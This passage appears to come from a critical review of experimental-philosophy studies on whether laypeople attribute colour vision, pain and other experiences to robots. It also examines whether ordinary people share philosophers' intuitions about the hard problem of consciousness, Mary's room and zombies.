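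| The android would ... | North America | Rest of the world | Native English speakers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| see colours | 5.96 | 5.54 | 5.58 | 5.64 |
| feel pain when injured | 4.70 | 4.16 | 4.40 | 4.14 |
| Difference | 1.26 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.50 |

In all four groups, people were 1.2 to 1.5 points more confident that the android would see colours than that it would feel pain. So this difference is not limited to North Americans or native English speakers.

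One of the study's statements used the verb "experience". North Americans agreed more strongly than other participants that the android would "experience sights and sounds", with an average of 6.09 compared with about 5.4. (The supplement gives 4.29 for the rest of the world, but this must be a misprint, because it is incompatible with the overall average of 5.50.) North Americans also gave the android higher ratings for making choices and having a personality, so they may simply have had a higher opinion of androids. The statement is better English than "experience red", but travel brochures use "experience the sights and sounds" to mean visiting a place.

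These figures are only a partial substitute for a test with Jimmy. The android looked exactly like a person and had a simulated human brain. Even the lowest average in the table is slightly above the midpoint, so no group, on average, denied that it felt pain. "Rest of the world" also combines dozens of countries that may differ from one another. The advertisements were in English, so the participants could all read a language that most people in the world can't. The comparison therefore gives some evidence about culture but little about language.

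Testing people in their own languages would be better, but it would make the ambiguity of "experience" harder to control. Many languages have no exact equivalent, so a translator would often have to choose between a verb for living through an event and one for perceiving or feeling something. That choice could determine how participants answer. "See" and "feel" are easier to translate, so similar answers in several languages would be better evidence that people everywhere distinguish seeing from feeling pain than that they understand "experience" in the same way.

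Reuter mentions a comparison of English and Korean speakers that found no major differences in how they think about pain. He also mentions that Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian found significant cultural differences when they repeated Knobe and Prinz's work on companies and other groups. Some attributions evidently vary more across cultures than others, so researchers have to check the answers about robots separately in each place. Even then, a few hundred volunteers from a country can show that a pattern occurs there, but not what share of the population has the concept.

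### The reverse meta-problem

In his 2022 dissertation, supervised by Sytsma and Fischer, Ozdemir uses evidence of this kind against philosophers who appeal to intuitions to defend the existence of phenomenal consciousness and of a gap in physical knowledge. He argues that this defence works only if the intuitions are natural and therefore widespread. Presumably this is because an intuition that people acquire by learning a theory is poor evidence for that theory. He concludes from the evidence that the intuitions are not widespread, so the defence fails.

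He then asks why we should believe that phenomenal consciousness exists at all when so few people find it intuitive, which he calls the "reverse meta-problem." He allows that someone may still need to explain the intuitions of the minority who have them, but considers that question less interesting and less important than philosophers have assumed. This position is more moderate than the title *No Problem* suggests.

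Realists might answer that they rely on what they notice in their own experience, not on what most people think. But then, as Sytsma argues with his potato chip example, the evidence should be just as plain to everyone else who tastes a chip.

The weakest part of Ozdemir's argument is the step from "natural" to "widespread". Few people have considered whether there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, but when a teacher tells them that there are, most find it absurd without any training to react that way. Their intuition is natural, but it was not widespread before the lesson. Problem intuitions could be similar. For the same reason, Chalmers's second claim, about near-universal factors, is harder to refute than his first. Ozdemir rejects the assumption that the intuitions have a widely shared basis, but a study of how people describe a box-sorting robot does not test it well. To do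 that, researchers would have to explain phenomenal consciousness to laypeople as neutrally as they can and then see how many find its existence obvious.

Lacking an intuition is also different from having the opposite one. If most voters have never heard of a candidate, she has little support, but they haven't rejected her. The robot studies suggest at most that many laypeople have not thought of experience as phenomenal. Realists should worry more if laypeople understood the idea and still saw no reason to believe in it.

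The reverse meta-problem is also awkward for some illusionists, though they might be expected to welcome it. Illusionists hold that phenomenal consciousness only seems to exist, and many of them attribute the appearance to mechanisms that all human brains share. If Ozdemir is right, those mechanisms do not produce the illusion in most people, at least without exposure to philosophy. Illusionists would then have to explain why it affects so few people, and what philosophy students learn might explain more of this than how the brain works.

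## What do ordinary judgements about colour and pain follow instead?

Whether or not laypeople's answers show that they lack a concept, we need to explain why they would say that the robot Jimmy sees red but feels no pain. As Reuter points out, the two states differ in several ways that have little to do with whether they are phenomenal. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing a colour is usually neither pleasant nor unpleasant. We feel pains in our bodies but see colours on the things around us. Pain also seems private, whereas anyone can look at the same red box. People's beliefs about what robots are for and what they are made of may matter too. Many explanations could fit just two answers, so it is useful to compare what they predict about other states and other beings.

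### Pleasant and unpleasant states

Sytsma and Machery first proposed that laypeople sort mental states by valence, their pleasantness or unpleasantness, and deny that a simple robot has any state with a valence. According to Sytsma, the idea came partly from the common view that robots have no pains or emotions. The proposal explains why people say that the robot sees red but deny that it feels pain, but so does the simpler idea that people think robots can perceive but not feel. Smells can distinguish between these explanations, because smelling a banana is a perception, like seeing red, but most people find the smell pleasant. If valence matters, people should be less willing to say that the robot smells banana than that it sees red.

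In a second study, Sytsma and Machery asked 106 laypeople whether Jimmy, or the student Timmy, felt anger or smelled banana. In a third, they asked 177 students, with an average age of about 20, about the smells of banana, vomit and isoamyl acetate. Isoamyl acetate is a compound that gives bananas much of their smell, but few people know it by that name. The table shows the mean answers on the usual seven-point scale.

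| Question | Robot | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Felt anger (second study) | 3.06 | 5.84 |
| Smelled banana (second study) | 3.89 | 5.83 |
| Smelled banana (third study) | 4.11 | 5.62 |
| Smelled vomit (third study) | 4.15 | 5.48 |
| Smelled isoamyl acetate (third study) | 5.31 | 5.68 |

People tended to deny that the robot felt anger, and asking whether it "was angry" made no difference. They were more willing to say that it smelled isoamyl acetate than that it smelled banana, although the two smells are nearly the same. Sytsma and Machery attribute this difference to the fact that people didn't know whether the unfamiliar chemical smelled pleasant, so they had no reason to deny that the robot could smell it.

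The evidence is weaker than the means suggest. The valence account predicts that people will deny that the robot smells banana or vomit, but the means for both were close to 4, "not sure". Most people weren't unsure, though. The standard deviation for banana in the second study was 2.42, whereas answers spread evenly over all seven points would give 2.0. Many participants must therefore have chosen numbers near the ends of the scale, some for yes and some for no. The difference between banana and anger is also unreliable, since chance alone would produce one at least as large about one time in six. And if people found vomit more unpleasant than banana is pleasant, a graded effect of valence should have made vomit score lower, but it didn't.

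The chemical's name raises another problem. "Isoamyl acetate" sounds like something a laboratory instrument detects, so participants may have taken "smell" in an informational sense when they read it, but thought of noses and appetites when they read "banana". In their overall analysis of each of the two studies, Sytsma and Machery found that people attributed the states more readily to the student than to the robot, but found no effect of the state or smell in question and no interaction between that and the type of agent. The case for valence in the third study therefore depends on separate comparisons between the chemical and each familiar smell.

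*Revisiting the Valence Account* (Sytsma 2013) presents new evidence against the valence explanation and proposes another. (Reuter dates Sytsma's change of mind to 2012.) Wesley Buckwalter and Mark Phelan ran two experiments, one on smells and one on emotions, and also concluded that valence did not affect what people attributed to a simple robot.

### Red on the box, pain in the body

Sytsma's new explanation is that most laypeople hold a naive view of colour and pain. They think that colours are in objects and pains are in body parts, whether or not anyone perceives them. They also think of seeing and feeling in much the same way, as picking up something that is already there. On this explanation, laypeople say that the robot Jimmy sees red because they think the red is there on the box. They deny that Jimmy feels pain because they think a metal arm, which has no flesh to hurt, has no pain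 in it to feel.

This explanation is simple and does not depend on valence, but it has difficulty with smells. If people think that the smell of a banana is in the banana or in the air around it, they should say that the robot smells it about as readily as they say that it sees red. The naive view also does not explain why people deny that the robot feels anger, since, according to Reuter, laypeople and experts alike regard emotions as mental states. People may simply believe that robots have no emotions, but if that explains their answers about anger, a similar belief might explain their answers about pain.

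Researchers can test the naive view without robots, which gives it an advantage over the valence account. If people think of pain as a condition of the body, they should accept that someone can have a pain without feeling it, or seem to feel a pain that isn't there.

### Pains that nobody feels

Most philosophers and pain scientists hold that anyone who has a pain feels it, and anyone who feels a pain has it. On this view, a chocolate bar can look different from how it is, but the experience of looking at it can't seem different from how it is. If pains are experiences, their appearance can't differ from their reality either. Reuter and Sytsma note that supporters' main argument is often that this view agrees with common sense.

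To test whether common sense does agree, Reuter and Sytsma (2020) adapted a philosopher's example. Seriously injured soldiers often behave normally during a battle, say that they feel no pain, and report severe pain only afterwards. Participants had to choose whether the injured soldier "has pain but does not feel it" or "has no pain" during the battle, and 70.2 per cent chose the first. In nearly all of their studies, about two-thirds of participants rejected the standard view. Reuter and Sytsma conclude that laypeople think unfelt pains are possible and even quite common. The students who said that a distracted patient was still in pain gave the same kind of answer.

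Reuter, Phillips and Sytsma (2014) tested the other half of the standard view. In their story, Jenny takes an antidepressant in the morning and is later walking down the street when it suddenly "feels like there is a pain in her ankle". Sixty-five per cent of participants said she might merely have hallucinated the pain. The researchers wanted to dissolve the supposed paradox that pain seems to be both something we perceive in the body and something we find by looking inward. They argue that the reasons for accepting the second claim are poor.

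Everyday language also provides some support. Reuter found in a collection of texts that people mostly say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" a severe one, and he and Sytsma found the same pattern in German. Similarly, we say that a coat looks blue in poor light and that it is blue in good light. Reuter told the University of Zurich's news service that this suggests we think of pain, like colours and smells, as outside the mind.

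The stories are less decisive than the percentages make them appear. The soldier feels severe pain once the battle is over, and it is natural to describe this as a pain he had all along, just as we might say that a woman with a bad back still has back pain while she sleeps. Jenny's story mentions a drug and says only that it "feels like" there is a pain, which gives participants a reason to doubt that there is one. Participants who said that she might have hallucinated the pain could have meant that it really hurt but that nothing was wrong with her ankle. If so, they agreed with the philosophers that a felt pain is a real one. Asking them if Jenny was hurting would have shown whether they meant this.

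An old puzzle also gives a reason not to take the location of pains too literally, though it does not show that pain is mental. If I have a pain in my finger and put the finger in my mouth, I do not seem to have a pain in my mouth. The same is true of holes, which are not experiences. A hole in a sock doesn't become a hole in the drawer when I put the sock away. Reuter reports that philosophers even disagree about whether the argument can be stated in Mandarin, which is a reason to be careful about inferring everyone's idea of pain from English sentences.

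### Several ideas of pain

Critics of the bodily interpretation argue that people ordinarily think about pain in more than one way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one in which saying that you feel a pain in your hand is like saying that you see a dark mark on it. You are reporting on the hand, and you could presumably be mistaken. But people also say that a pain has gone as soon as a tablet stops it hurting, even though the injury has not healed, and then by "pain" they seem to mean the feeling.

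Liu (2021) argues that the word "pain" has several related senses, while Borg and colleagues (2020) argue that the concept itself is "polyeidic", meaning roughly that it combines several ideas. *Pain Priors, Polyeidism, and Predictive Power* responds to evidence of this kind by investigating how individuals differ in their ordinary thinking about pain. Reuter reports that experiments by Salomons and colleagues also suggest that people's views depend strongly on context. He replies that none of this makes the standard view an accurate account of common sense, because people who have several ideas of pain do not simply identify it with a feeling.

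That reply is fair, but the critics' point also weakens the naive view. If "pain" can mean either a bodily condition or an experience, the answers about the soldier may show only which meaning participants had in mind when they read about injuries. The phrase "see red" raised the same difficulty. The answers about the robot cannot show which meaning participants used, because a robot that has neither flesh nor experiences lacks pain in both senses. Also, 30 per cent of participants gave the philosophers' answer about the soldier, even though the story encouraged them to think about his wounds.

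### Is the tomato red?

The naive view also requires laypeople to think that colours belong to objects, a position philosophers call realism about colour. The evidence that laypeople hold this view is mixed. In an experiment by Cohen and Nichols (2010), which Reuter describes, a human and an alien look at the same ripe tomato. The human says it is red, and the alien says it is green. Participants could say that the human was right, that the alien was right, or that there was no fact of the matter. Cohen and Nichols counted either of the first two answers as realist. For colour, 47 per cent of participants gave a realist answer, compared with 69.1 per cent when the disagreement was about the shape of a CD and 27.5 per cent when it was about a taste.

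These figures probably understate realism about colour. Nearly a third of participants gave a non-realist answer even about shape, and presumably few of them believed that the shape of a CD depends on who is looking at it. Some may have been unwilling to take sides. The third option also describes the main alternative to realism poorly. Someone who thinks colour depends on the viewer can still think there are facts about it, for example that the tomato is red for humans and green for the alien.

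Roberts, Andow and Schmidtke (2014) mainly challenged the experiment's methods, and in the first of their studies 72.3 per cent of participants gave realist answers. Adams and Hansen are cautious about both sets of results. They argue that tomatoes are too favourable an example, and that researchers should also ask about rainbows, mirrors and objects in unusual light. This seems right if the question is whether people have a general theory of colour. Their point matters less for explaining the answers about Jimmy, because a painted box in a room is as ordinary an object as a tomato.

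The low figure for taste may help the naive view explain why people were readier to say that the robot saw red than that it smelled banana. If people think that the taste of food depends on who is eating it, they may think something similar about smells, and so have less reason to suppose that the smell of a banana is simply there for a robot to detect. This would also fit Malle's finding that people group taste with hunger and pain rather than with perceiving. But Sytsma and Machery asked about smells, not tastes, and no one in these studies answered both kinds of question.

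The evidence for the naive view currently combines some groups' judgements about tomatoes and wounded soldiers with other groups' judgements about robots. Asking the same people about both would test the explanation more directly. If the naive view is right, people who say that the tomato is red whoever looks at it should be more likely to say that the robot Jimmy sees red. People who think that the wounded soldier has no pain should be no more likely than others to say that Jimmy sees red, but they would need a different reason for denying that Jimmy feels pain.

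### What the robot is for

Buckwalter and Phelan think that people's answers about Jimmy depend on their assumptions about the robot rather than on their ideas of pain or smell. In their two experiments, participants' judgements about whether the robot smelled things or felt emotions followed what they took its function to be. We have a reason to think that a robot can smell bananas if a company built it to sort fruit by ripeness, but not if the company built it to move boxes.

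This fits the original results fairly well. Jimmy's task was to find a box by its colour, so he had to see colours in some sense. Nothing in the story suggests that anyone built him to be hurt or get angry. The idea also explains why people were readier to say that he smelled isoamyl acetate, because a machine is more likely to be built to detect chemicals than to enjoy fruit. It explains the electric shock less well. Jimmy did not try to move the box again after the shock. Pain is useful for this kind of avoidance, but people still denied that he felt any.

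### Signs of agency

Arico, Fiala, Goldberg and Nichols (2011) emphasise much simpler features. They propose that signs such as eyes or distinctive movements automatically prompt us to attribute mental states. One of their examples is a well-known film from 1944 in which two triangles and a circle move around a screen. Viewers readily describe the shapes as if they had minds, though the shapes have no faces and hardly behave like animals. McLaughlin and Rose discuss this proposal, which Fiala and colleagues later applied to Jimmy.

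These signs lead people to attribute both seeing and pain, so they cannot by themselves explain why people answer differently about the two. Deliberate reasoning would have to suppress the inclination to attribute pain, and its effect would have to be strong, because people did not say that Jimmy felt pain even when he had a face with changing expressions.

McLaughlin and Rose think Arico and colleagues may well be right about our gut reactions. But they suggest that what we believe a robot is made of could stop us from attributing pain to it without stopping us from attributing beliefs, preferences and intentions.

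### Silicon babies

McLaughlin and Rose tested whether a robot's material matters even when it behaves exactly like an animal. Their participants read that a Japanese company had built silicon and steel robot babies that no one could tell from real ones, even after caring for them for a day. The robot babies cried when pinched, wrinkled their noses when a fly landed on them, and needed their nappies changed. The company had also made robot koalas, praying mantises and Venus flytraps.

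Participants then read about matched pairs, such as a baby called Jane and her robot double, Jane-R. A bee stings both, a fly lands on each one's nose, both are in the sun, and someone presses on each one's arm. For each event, participants rated their agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), that each felt a sensation of pain, an itch, warmth or pressure. Of 100 people recruited online, 81 answered all the comprehension questions correctly.

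Participants were much more willing to attribute sensations to the living things than to the robots. The effect was very large, with a partial eta squared of 0.757. This statistic is the variation due to one factor as a share of that variation plus random error. McLaughlin and Rose also report a trend for more people to attribute sensations to the Venus flytrap than to the robot baby, although the robot behaved exactly like a human baby. They suggest that people regard a plant's material as closer to ours than a robot's is, but add that this guess needs testing.

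A second study, with 170 people after exclusions, included the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those who passed it were generally slightly less willing to attribute sensations to the robots. Sytsma and Machery, by contrast, found no correlation between scores on the same test and whether people said that Jimmy saw blue. Careful thought may make people slightly more doubtful that robots have bodily sensations, without much changing their opinion about whether robots see.

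The design probably exaggerated the effect. The story stressed that the robots were silicon-based and had chips instead of neurons, and participants always rated the robot just before its living double, so they may have assumed that the two answers should differ. But this alone can hardly explain such a large effect. According to Reuter, researchers nearly agree that a being's physical make-up is central to whether people attribute conscious states to it, though he cites Phelan and Buckwalter as dissenters.

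### Which explanations leave room for the concept?

The explanations make different predictions about the robot, and the predictions would differ more if its arms were covered in living skin. The table assumes people apply each explanation on its own.

| What people go by | Does it see red? | Does it smell banana? | Does it feel pain? | Would living skin make pain more likely? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
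| Valence | Yes | No | No | No |
| Naive view | Yes | Yes, if smells are in things | No | Yes |
| Function | Yes, for its task | Only if its task requires it | No, unless built for it | Only if skin suggests a new function |
| Signs of agency | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless reflection prevents it | No |
| Physical make-up | Yes, if seeing needs no living body | Depends on whether smelling needs one | No | Yes |
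| Actual answers | Yes (5.15) | Divided (3.89 and 4.11) | No (2.54) | Not asked |

Each explanation in the table needs some addition to match people's actual answers, and people may well rely on several of these things at once. The explanations also differ in what they imply about whether laypeople have an implicit concept of phenomenal consciousness.

If people sorted states by valence, they would be paying attention to how some states feel, because a pleasant state is one that feels good. They would therefore have some idea of felt experience, but their concept would be narrower than the philosophers' because it would exclude neutral experiences such as seeing a red box.

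The naive view gives Sytsma's argument its strongest support, since he holds that people with the concept treat redness and painfulness as qualities of mental states. But the soldier study can also support the view that laypeople have the concept. To say that the soldier has a pain he doesn't feel, people have to distinguish the pain from the feeling of it, and philosophers mean the feeling when they call pain phenomenally conscious. Reuter takes the evidence to show that people distinguish pains from feelings of pain and colours from experiences of colour, but pay more attention to bodies and objects than to feelings and experiences. He concludes that they probably think about phenomenal consciousness much less often than philosophers have assumed, which is compatible with having the concept.

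Sytsma could reply that "feel" here means only "notice". A cook may fail to notice the smell of gas in her kitchen, and we can say so without any idea of phenomenal qualities. The soldier story does not rule out this reading, because a soldier too busy fighting to notice his pain also has no experience of it.

Explaining these judgements by function doesn't settle whether people have the philosophical conception of experience. Buckwalter and Phelan present their findings as a defence of that conception, and they are right that people could have it and still use a robot's function to decide whether the robot has experiences. But people who thought of pain and smell only as things a creature does would give the same answers.

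Signs of agency are harder to classify because the proposal about them involves both fast and slow thinking. Sytsma welcomes it because a fast process that attributes all sorts of mental states together does not separate phenomenal states from others. He takes this to support his claim that the distinction is not obvious. But people might have an implicit concept that they use only in slower thought. If McLaughlin and Rose are right that a robot's material makes people withhold sensations but not beliefs, then in slower thought people do draw a line close to the one philosophers draw.

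The findings about silicon babies are the most favourable to an implicit concept. Sytsma and Machery required that people distinguish beings for some reason other than behaviour or function, and McLaughlin and Rose's participants distinguished a baby from a robot that behaved identically. The naive view can explain this for pain, because on that view silicon has no flesh to hurt. It explains warmth and pressure less well, because the sun shone on both babies and someone pressed on both arms. A natural explanation is that people take a living body as evidence of feeling, much as John Stuart Mill inferred that other people have feelings partly because their bodies are like his. However, all four sensations were bodily, and an artificial body hardly affected people's confidence that Sytsma and Snater's imagined duplicates would see colours.

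## Do laypeople think consciousness is hard to explain?

In the robot experiments, researchers look for the concept of phenomenal consciousness in how people sort mental states. They can also ask people whether experience is hard to explain. Someone who wonders how activity in nerve cells could amount to the feeling of a toothache must have noticed that feeling and thought about it separately from what the brain does. So if most laypeople have such problem intuitions, they presumably have at least part of the philosophers' concept. But plenty of physicalist philosophers have the concept and see no special problem, so finding that few laypeople have problem intuitions would be only weak evidence that they lack the concept.

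Other beliefs can produce similar answers. Many people believe in a soul that survives death, but they may think of it as the part of them that chooses and remembers, without considering how anything feels. Others believe that the whole mind is non-physical, including the part that does arithmetic. Neither belief requires the concept of phenomenal consciousness. The hard problem is about experience, and it troubles people who think that science could explain how we do arithmetic but not why a toothache hurts. Someone could even have this intuition without believing in anything non-physical, if they think that pain is a brain process but that we will never understand how it could be one.

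### Could science explain a headache?

Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2017), in *Can Science Explain the Human Mind?*, asked people how strongly they agreed that science could one day fully explain psychological phenomena ranging from love to basic perceptual processes. People agreed less the more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, as we would expect if they had problem intuitions.

Sytsma and Ozdemir objected that for the vast majority of the phenomena, the average answer was still on the "agree" side of the midpoint. People can think that one phenomenon is harder to explain than another without thinking that science can't explain it. Disagreement was especially low for the kind of example philosophers favour. Fischer and Sytsma's *Zombie Intuitions* reports that in one of the studies, only 7 per cent of participants disagreed that science could one day fully explain having headaches,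 and 8 per cent disagreed about telling temperature by touch.

The objection is fair, but the low figures may also be misleading. A doctor can explain a headache by pointing out that the patient has given up coffee, and participants may have had that sort of explanation in mind. Chalmers hopes for a science of consciousness that adds new basic laws connecting experience with physical processes, so even he could agree that science might one day explain headaches. Some of the doubts may also have come from discomfort rather than from a judgment about what science can explain. Gottlieb and Lombrozo also asked whether the idea of a full scientific explanation made people uncomfortable, and someone who dislikes the thought of a science of love has a motive for calling it impossible.

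### Is pain just brain activity?

*Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?* reports four experiments by Rodrigo Díaz. He chose pain because earlier work suggested that it was the state most likely to make people think consciousness is hard to explain. In the first experiment, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in one brain region, the dorsal posterior insula, and that the exact location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar story about water and H2O. Philosophers have long used this comparison to argue that neuroscience leaves out how pain feels, whereas chemistry tells us everything about what water is.

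Participants rated two statements about pain from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 6 ("strongly agree"). One was that activity in this region fully explains the properties of pain, and the other was that the feeling of pain is just that activity. The average rating for full explanation was 4.38 for both pain and water. The table shows how many people agreed with the statements about pain in the first three experiments.

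| What participants read | Activity fully explains pain | Pain is just the activity |
|---|---|---|
| The findings about the brain (58 people) | 81% | 79% |
| All, some or none of the findings (64 people) | 81% | 77% |
| That the relationship is controversial (60 people) | 47% | 57% |

The second experiment tested whether the scientific story had pushed people into agreeing. The amount of information made no significant difference, but with only about 21 people in each group, Díaz could easily have missed a moderate effect. Overall, people agreed more with the statements about water than with those about pain.

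In the third experiment, participants read that pain is subjective and brain activity objective, and that people have debated how the two are related for centuries. Agreement fell to about half. Díaz and two other coders then sorted the reasons given by the 26 people who denied that pain is just brain activity. They classed 15 answers as problem intuitions, such as the remark that pain is "more than just neural activity", and 15 as doubts about the state of the science, counting four answers in both groups. The other coders often disagreed with Díaz, so these counts are rough.

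The fourth experiment, with 119 people, is the most informative. Participants rated the two earlier statements and two opposing ones: that pain is a different thing from the brain activity, and that the activity cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. When Díaz combined the four ratings, 41 per cent of participants leaned towards a problem intuition, 48 per cent leaned the other way, and 11 per cent were exactly in the middle. He concludes that problem intuitions are not widespread. Fischer and Sytsma, referring to three of his studies, say that no more than a quarter of participants in any of them shared these intuitions. But 41 per cent is a large minority, and with a sample of this size the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to a half.

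Asking about both sides also revealed a weakness in the earlier experiments. On the seven-point scale, the average answer was 4.24 for the statement that brain activity fully explains pain and 4.33 for the statement that it cannot explain what it is like to feel pain. Participants as a group leaned slightly towards both, although the two statements nearly contradict each other. People tend to agree with questionnaire statements, and in the first three experiments every statement about pain described it as nothing more than brain activity or as fully explained by brain activity. The figures of around 80 per cent are therefore probably too high. The fourth experiment balanced the statements, but participants read in its story that only the person in pain can feel it and that the question is still under debate, which may have encouraged problem intuitions.

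Díaz also found that people who thought the science in the story was good and complete had fewer problem intuitions. He infers that the intuitions come from doubts about the science, not from anything about consciousness, and even that there may be no hard problem. But anyone convinced that pain is more than brain activity has a reason to rate research poorly if it seems to equate the two. Díaz considered this possibility and tested whether people's tendency to look inward explained the link. It didn't, but his measure of that tendency used items about being in touch with one's emotions and feeling close to someone in silence, for example, which have little to do with noticing how a pain feels. The statements also named a single brain region. A neuroscientist who thinks that pain depends on several regions would reject them for that reason alone, so the 41 per cent may include people without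 problem intuitions.

### Consciousness and digestion

*Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Non-physical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked laypeople whether consciousness and digestion each consist of something physical, whether physical things are necessary and sufficient for them, and whether they interact with the physical world. Because digestion is uncontroversially physical, the comparison can show whether people have doubts about consciousness or just about science. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness, and both physicalist and non-physicalist attitudes were common.

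The survey suggests that many laypeople don't see consciousness as distinct from the physical, but that more than a few do. This is a problem for anyone who assumes that laypeople all think alike. *Consciousness isn’t “hard”—it’s human psychology that makes it so!*, for example, describes illusionists and realists as agreeing that we see consciousness as distinct from the physical, and disagreeing only about why.

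People who believed more strongly in an immortal soul were also more likely to give non-physicalist answers about consciousness. Someone who expects to survive the death of her body already has a reason to deny that consciousness needs a body, even if she has never found the feeling of pain puzzling. Laypeople also often use "conscious" to mean awake, aware and in control, so a non-physicalist answer could be about the self that makes decisions. The survey is therefore better evidence about belief in a non-physical mind than about problem intuitions. Researchers could separate the two by adding questions about memory and arithmetic. People who think the whole mind is non-physical should answer these as they answer questions about consciousness, while people puzzled only by experience should answer them more as they answer questions about digestion.

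### What Mary does not know

Laypeople agree most with philosophers about the story of Mary, a colour scientist who has never seen red. Gregory, Hendrickx and Turner, in *Who knows what Mary Knew?*, put a version of it to members of the US public. 82.1 per cent said that Mary does not know what it is like to see red until she sees it, and this answer was common in every demographic group.

That answer is only the first step of the argument against physicalism, and many physicalists accept it. David Lewis, for example, held that when Mary sees red she gains no new fact, only the abilities to imagine, remember and recognise it. A person can believe both that pain is a brain process and that you have to feel it to know what it is like. About four in five people in Díaz's first experiment accepted that pain is a brain process. If that figure and the one for Mary held in a single population, at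 least six in ten people would accept both ideas.

It is less clear whether people need the concept of phenomenal consciousness to give the popular answer about Mary. On the naive view, red is a quality of tomatoes and roses that Mary has never come across. She would then not know what red looks like, just as you don't know what a person looks like if you have only read about them. But people who give the popular answer at least distinguish what Mary can learn from books from what she can learn by looking, and "what it looks like" is close to how philosophers explain phenomenal qualities. The result is some of the best evidence that laypeople have a concept of how red looks, even if they think of redness as a quality of the rose.

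The psychologist Iris Berent explains such answers without attributing to people any insight into experience. In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology* (2023), she argues that people intuitively locate a person's essence in the body and think of knowledge as less bodily. Seeing a colour seems to involve the eyes, so people expect it to change a person more than learning how colour vision works would. If Berent is right, people think that seeing red would transform Mary because they regard seeing as more physical than knowing, whereas the story is meant to suggest that seeing red involves something beyond the physical.

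### Zombies and duplicates

A philosophical zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experience. Chalmers argues that we can conceive of such a being, and that what we can conceive of in the right way is possible in principle. He concludes that the physical facts do not guarantee experience. In a survey of professional philosophers that Fischer and Sytsma cite, about 60 per cent thought zombies were conceivable and 16 per cent thought they weren't.

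Asking laypeople the same question is difficult. In a preliminary study, Fischer and Sytsma asked whether a story of this kind was conceivable and whether it was contradictory. People who understood both words as philosophers do should have tended to give opposite answers. The answers showed no such pattern, and about a quarter of participants either agreed with both descriptions or disagreed with both.

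In their main experiment, Fischer and Sytsma instead gave participants a story and asked what the being in it would be like. In the story, future scientists scan a person and build an exact physical duplicate, which behaves just like the original, but "all is dark inside". Some participants read about a "zombie" and others about a "duplicate". Of 638 eligible people, 247 passed the attention and comprehension checks, and 188 of those clearly accepted that the being had a normal brain and behaved normally. The table shows how many of the 188 disagreed with each statement.

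| Statement | "Zombie" | "Duplicate" |
|---|---|---|
| It could have conscious experiences | 32% | 20% |
| It would have an inner mental life, including feelings | 40% | 20% |
| It would be sentient and experience its surroundings | 31% | 16% |
| There is something it would feel like to be it | 31% | 22% |

The word "zombie" made a clear difference to the answers about inner life and sentience. For conscious experiences, the difference was significant only on a one-sided test, and for the last statement it wasn't significant. Fischer and Sytsma attribute the effect to horror films, whose zombies have rotting bodies and blank minds. They argue that the word brings this picture to mind so strongly that readers cannot completely suppress it, even when the story contradicts it. They estimate that the word accounts for up to half of the apparent conceivability of philosophical zombies, and they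 conclude that most laypeople cannot conceive of such beings.

Chalmers (2022), in *Comments on Fischer and Sytsma (2021)*, replies that the effect is unsurprising because a zombie has no consciousness by definition. He adds that philosophers made the same argument for years with labels such as "absent qualia" and "imitation man". His more important objection is that participants weren't asked in either version whether a physical duplicate without experience is conceivable. Chalmers would answer "Yes, of course!" if asked whether a duplicate of himself would be conscious, because he thinks it would be in the actual world, yet he has as strong a problem intuition as anyone.

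Chalmers's point about the definition is less convincing, because participants did not receive the definition. The story introduced "zombie" as a name for the physical duplicate, and most people who read that version did not deny that it was conscious. But his objection to the question seems right. Fischer and Sytsma reply in advance that participants were told to imagine a being that is dark inside, so those who still call it conscious have failed to imagine a zombie. This reply works only if participants understood the metaphor as intended, and Fischer and Sytsma concede that "dark inside" can also mean "full of bad thoughts and feelings". A person who read it that way would have no reason to deny that the duplicate was conscious.

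They find support in a study by Peressini that avoided the metaphor. He asked students whether a medical procedure could remove their inner experience without changing their brain or behaviour, and whether there could be a person identical to them who had no inner experience. Only 8 and 12 per cent gave answers that imply zombies are possible. However, people normally take a question about a medical procedure to be about what could really happen, whereas the argument only needs zombies to be possible in principle, even if the laws of nature rule them out.

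The zombie experiment also provides some evidence about the concept itself. People's ratings of conscious experiences, inner mental life and sentience rose and fell together, which suggests that they were using a single concept. Their ratings of the statement that there is something it would feel like to be the creature were only weakly related to the rest. Fischer and Sytsma take this as a sign that the philosophers' concept differs from the everyday one. But their earlier tests had suggested that people find the statement hard to understand, so the result may reflect Nagel's phrase more than laypeople's concept. They also presented the statement on a separate page, which could have weakened the relationship slightly.

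Keith Frankish (2022), a leading illusionist philosopher, suspects that such thought experiments tacitly encourage people to adopt particular theories of consciousness. If so, even a large majority in favour of zombies would not show that people had problem intuitions before they read the story.

### Intuitions that need prompting

Sytsma and Ozdemir argued from their 2019 robot experiment that most people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness and so have nothing to be puzzled by. Chalmers replied in 2020 that the hard problem does not require the general concept. People may have specific phenomenal concepts, such as how pain feels or how red looks, and any one of these is enough to raise the problem.

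This reply defends the meta-problem better than the obviousness claim. If people are puzzled by pain and separately by colour, there are problem intuitions to explain, even if nobody outside philosophy groups the two together. But puzzlement about pain doesn't show that people have the general concept, which the obviousness claim requires. Díaz's results fit Chalmers's reply fairly well, since they suggest that a sizeable minority has problem intuitions about pain alone. Díaz expects such intuitions about colour to be rarer, because people are more willing to say that robots see red than that they feel pain, but he did not test this prediction.

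Chalmers also treats problem intuitions as dispositions, which people can have without ever having made the relevant judgements. He thinks most people have them, or at least most reflective people in today's Western societies. On this view, many of the 80 per cent who accepted that brain activity fully explains pain might change their minds once someone pointed out the difficulty. Agreement did fall sharply in Díaz's third experiment, when the story mentioned that the relationship was controversial.

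It is hard to say whether the new story revealed an existing disposition or created a new doubt. Many people become less certain about any subject when told that experts disagree about it. Díaz left water out of his last two experiments, but it would have been a useful comparison. Researchers could tell participants that scientists still debate whether water is just H2O. If agreement fell as far as it did for pain, the prompt would merely have made people cautious. If it fell much less, Chalmers could argue that something about pain had made people receptive. He would also have to specify how much prompting is allowed, because a long enough philosophy course could probably produce a disposition that wasn't there before.

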